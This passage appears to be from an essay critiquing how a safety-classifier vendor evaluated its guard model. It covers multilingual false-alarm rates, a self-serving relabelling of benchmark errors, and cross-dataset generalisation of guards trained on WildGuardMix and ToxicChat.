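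*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the repair partial for every group, but it compares these rates with the 4.3% for English on other benchmarks. If we compare them with the English rate in the table instead, the repair seems to have worked for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, so an unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation for Hindi and Thai.

The company attributes the remaining problem to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% of its Indic training data and 30.1% of its Southeast Asian data. This is inconsistent with its own figures, since the shares are even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for the European group (26.7%). A simple correlation between language and label doesn't explain the problem either, since most Indic training examples are safe. The underlying language model may handle Hindi and Thai less well, but we can't tell from the false-alarm rates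 alone.

### Harmful by whose rules?

The company also reviewed 1,420 of its classifier's apparent errors and decided that the benchmark label was wrong in 51.5% of them. One benchmark, for example, labels a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. Correcting these labels reduced the share of missed harmful requests from 9.5% to 3.1%.

The method favours the classifier, although the example is persuasive. The reviewers looked only at cases where the classifier and the benchmark disagreed, so they couldn't find any where both were wrong. They also judged those cases by the company's own rules, which had been used to generate the training data, so the lower figure measures agreement with one company's idea of harm.

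Different datasets seem to reflect different ideas of harm, or at least contain different cues for it. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained the same kind of guard on different collections of requests. The guard trained on WildGuardMix had an F1 of 88.87 on that collection's test data and 69.25 on ToxicChat. The guard trained on ToxicChat had an F1 of 83.69 on ToxicChat and 73.80 on WildGuardMix. These drops could occur because a guard learned a shortcut that works only in its own collection, or because it correctly learned a definition of harm that the other collection doesn't share.

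Relabelling some requests from each collection under the other's rules would help distinguish between these explanations. Prompting the guard to generate reasons for its decisions would be less reliable because, as Islam and colleagues note, a model's written reasons don't necessarily reflect how it reached its decision.
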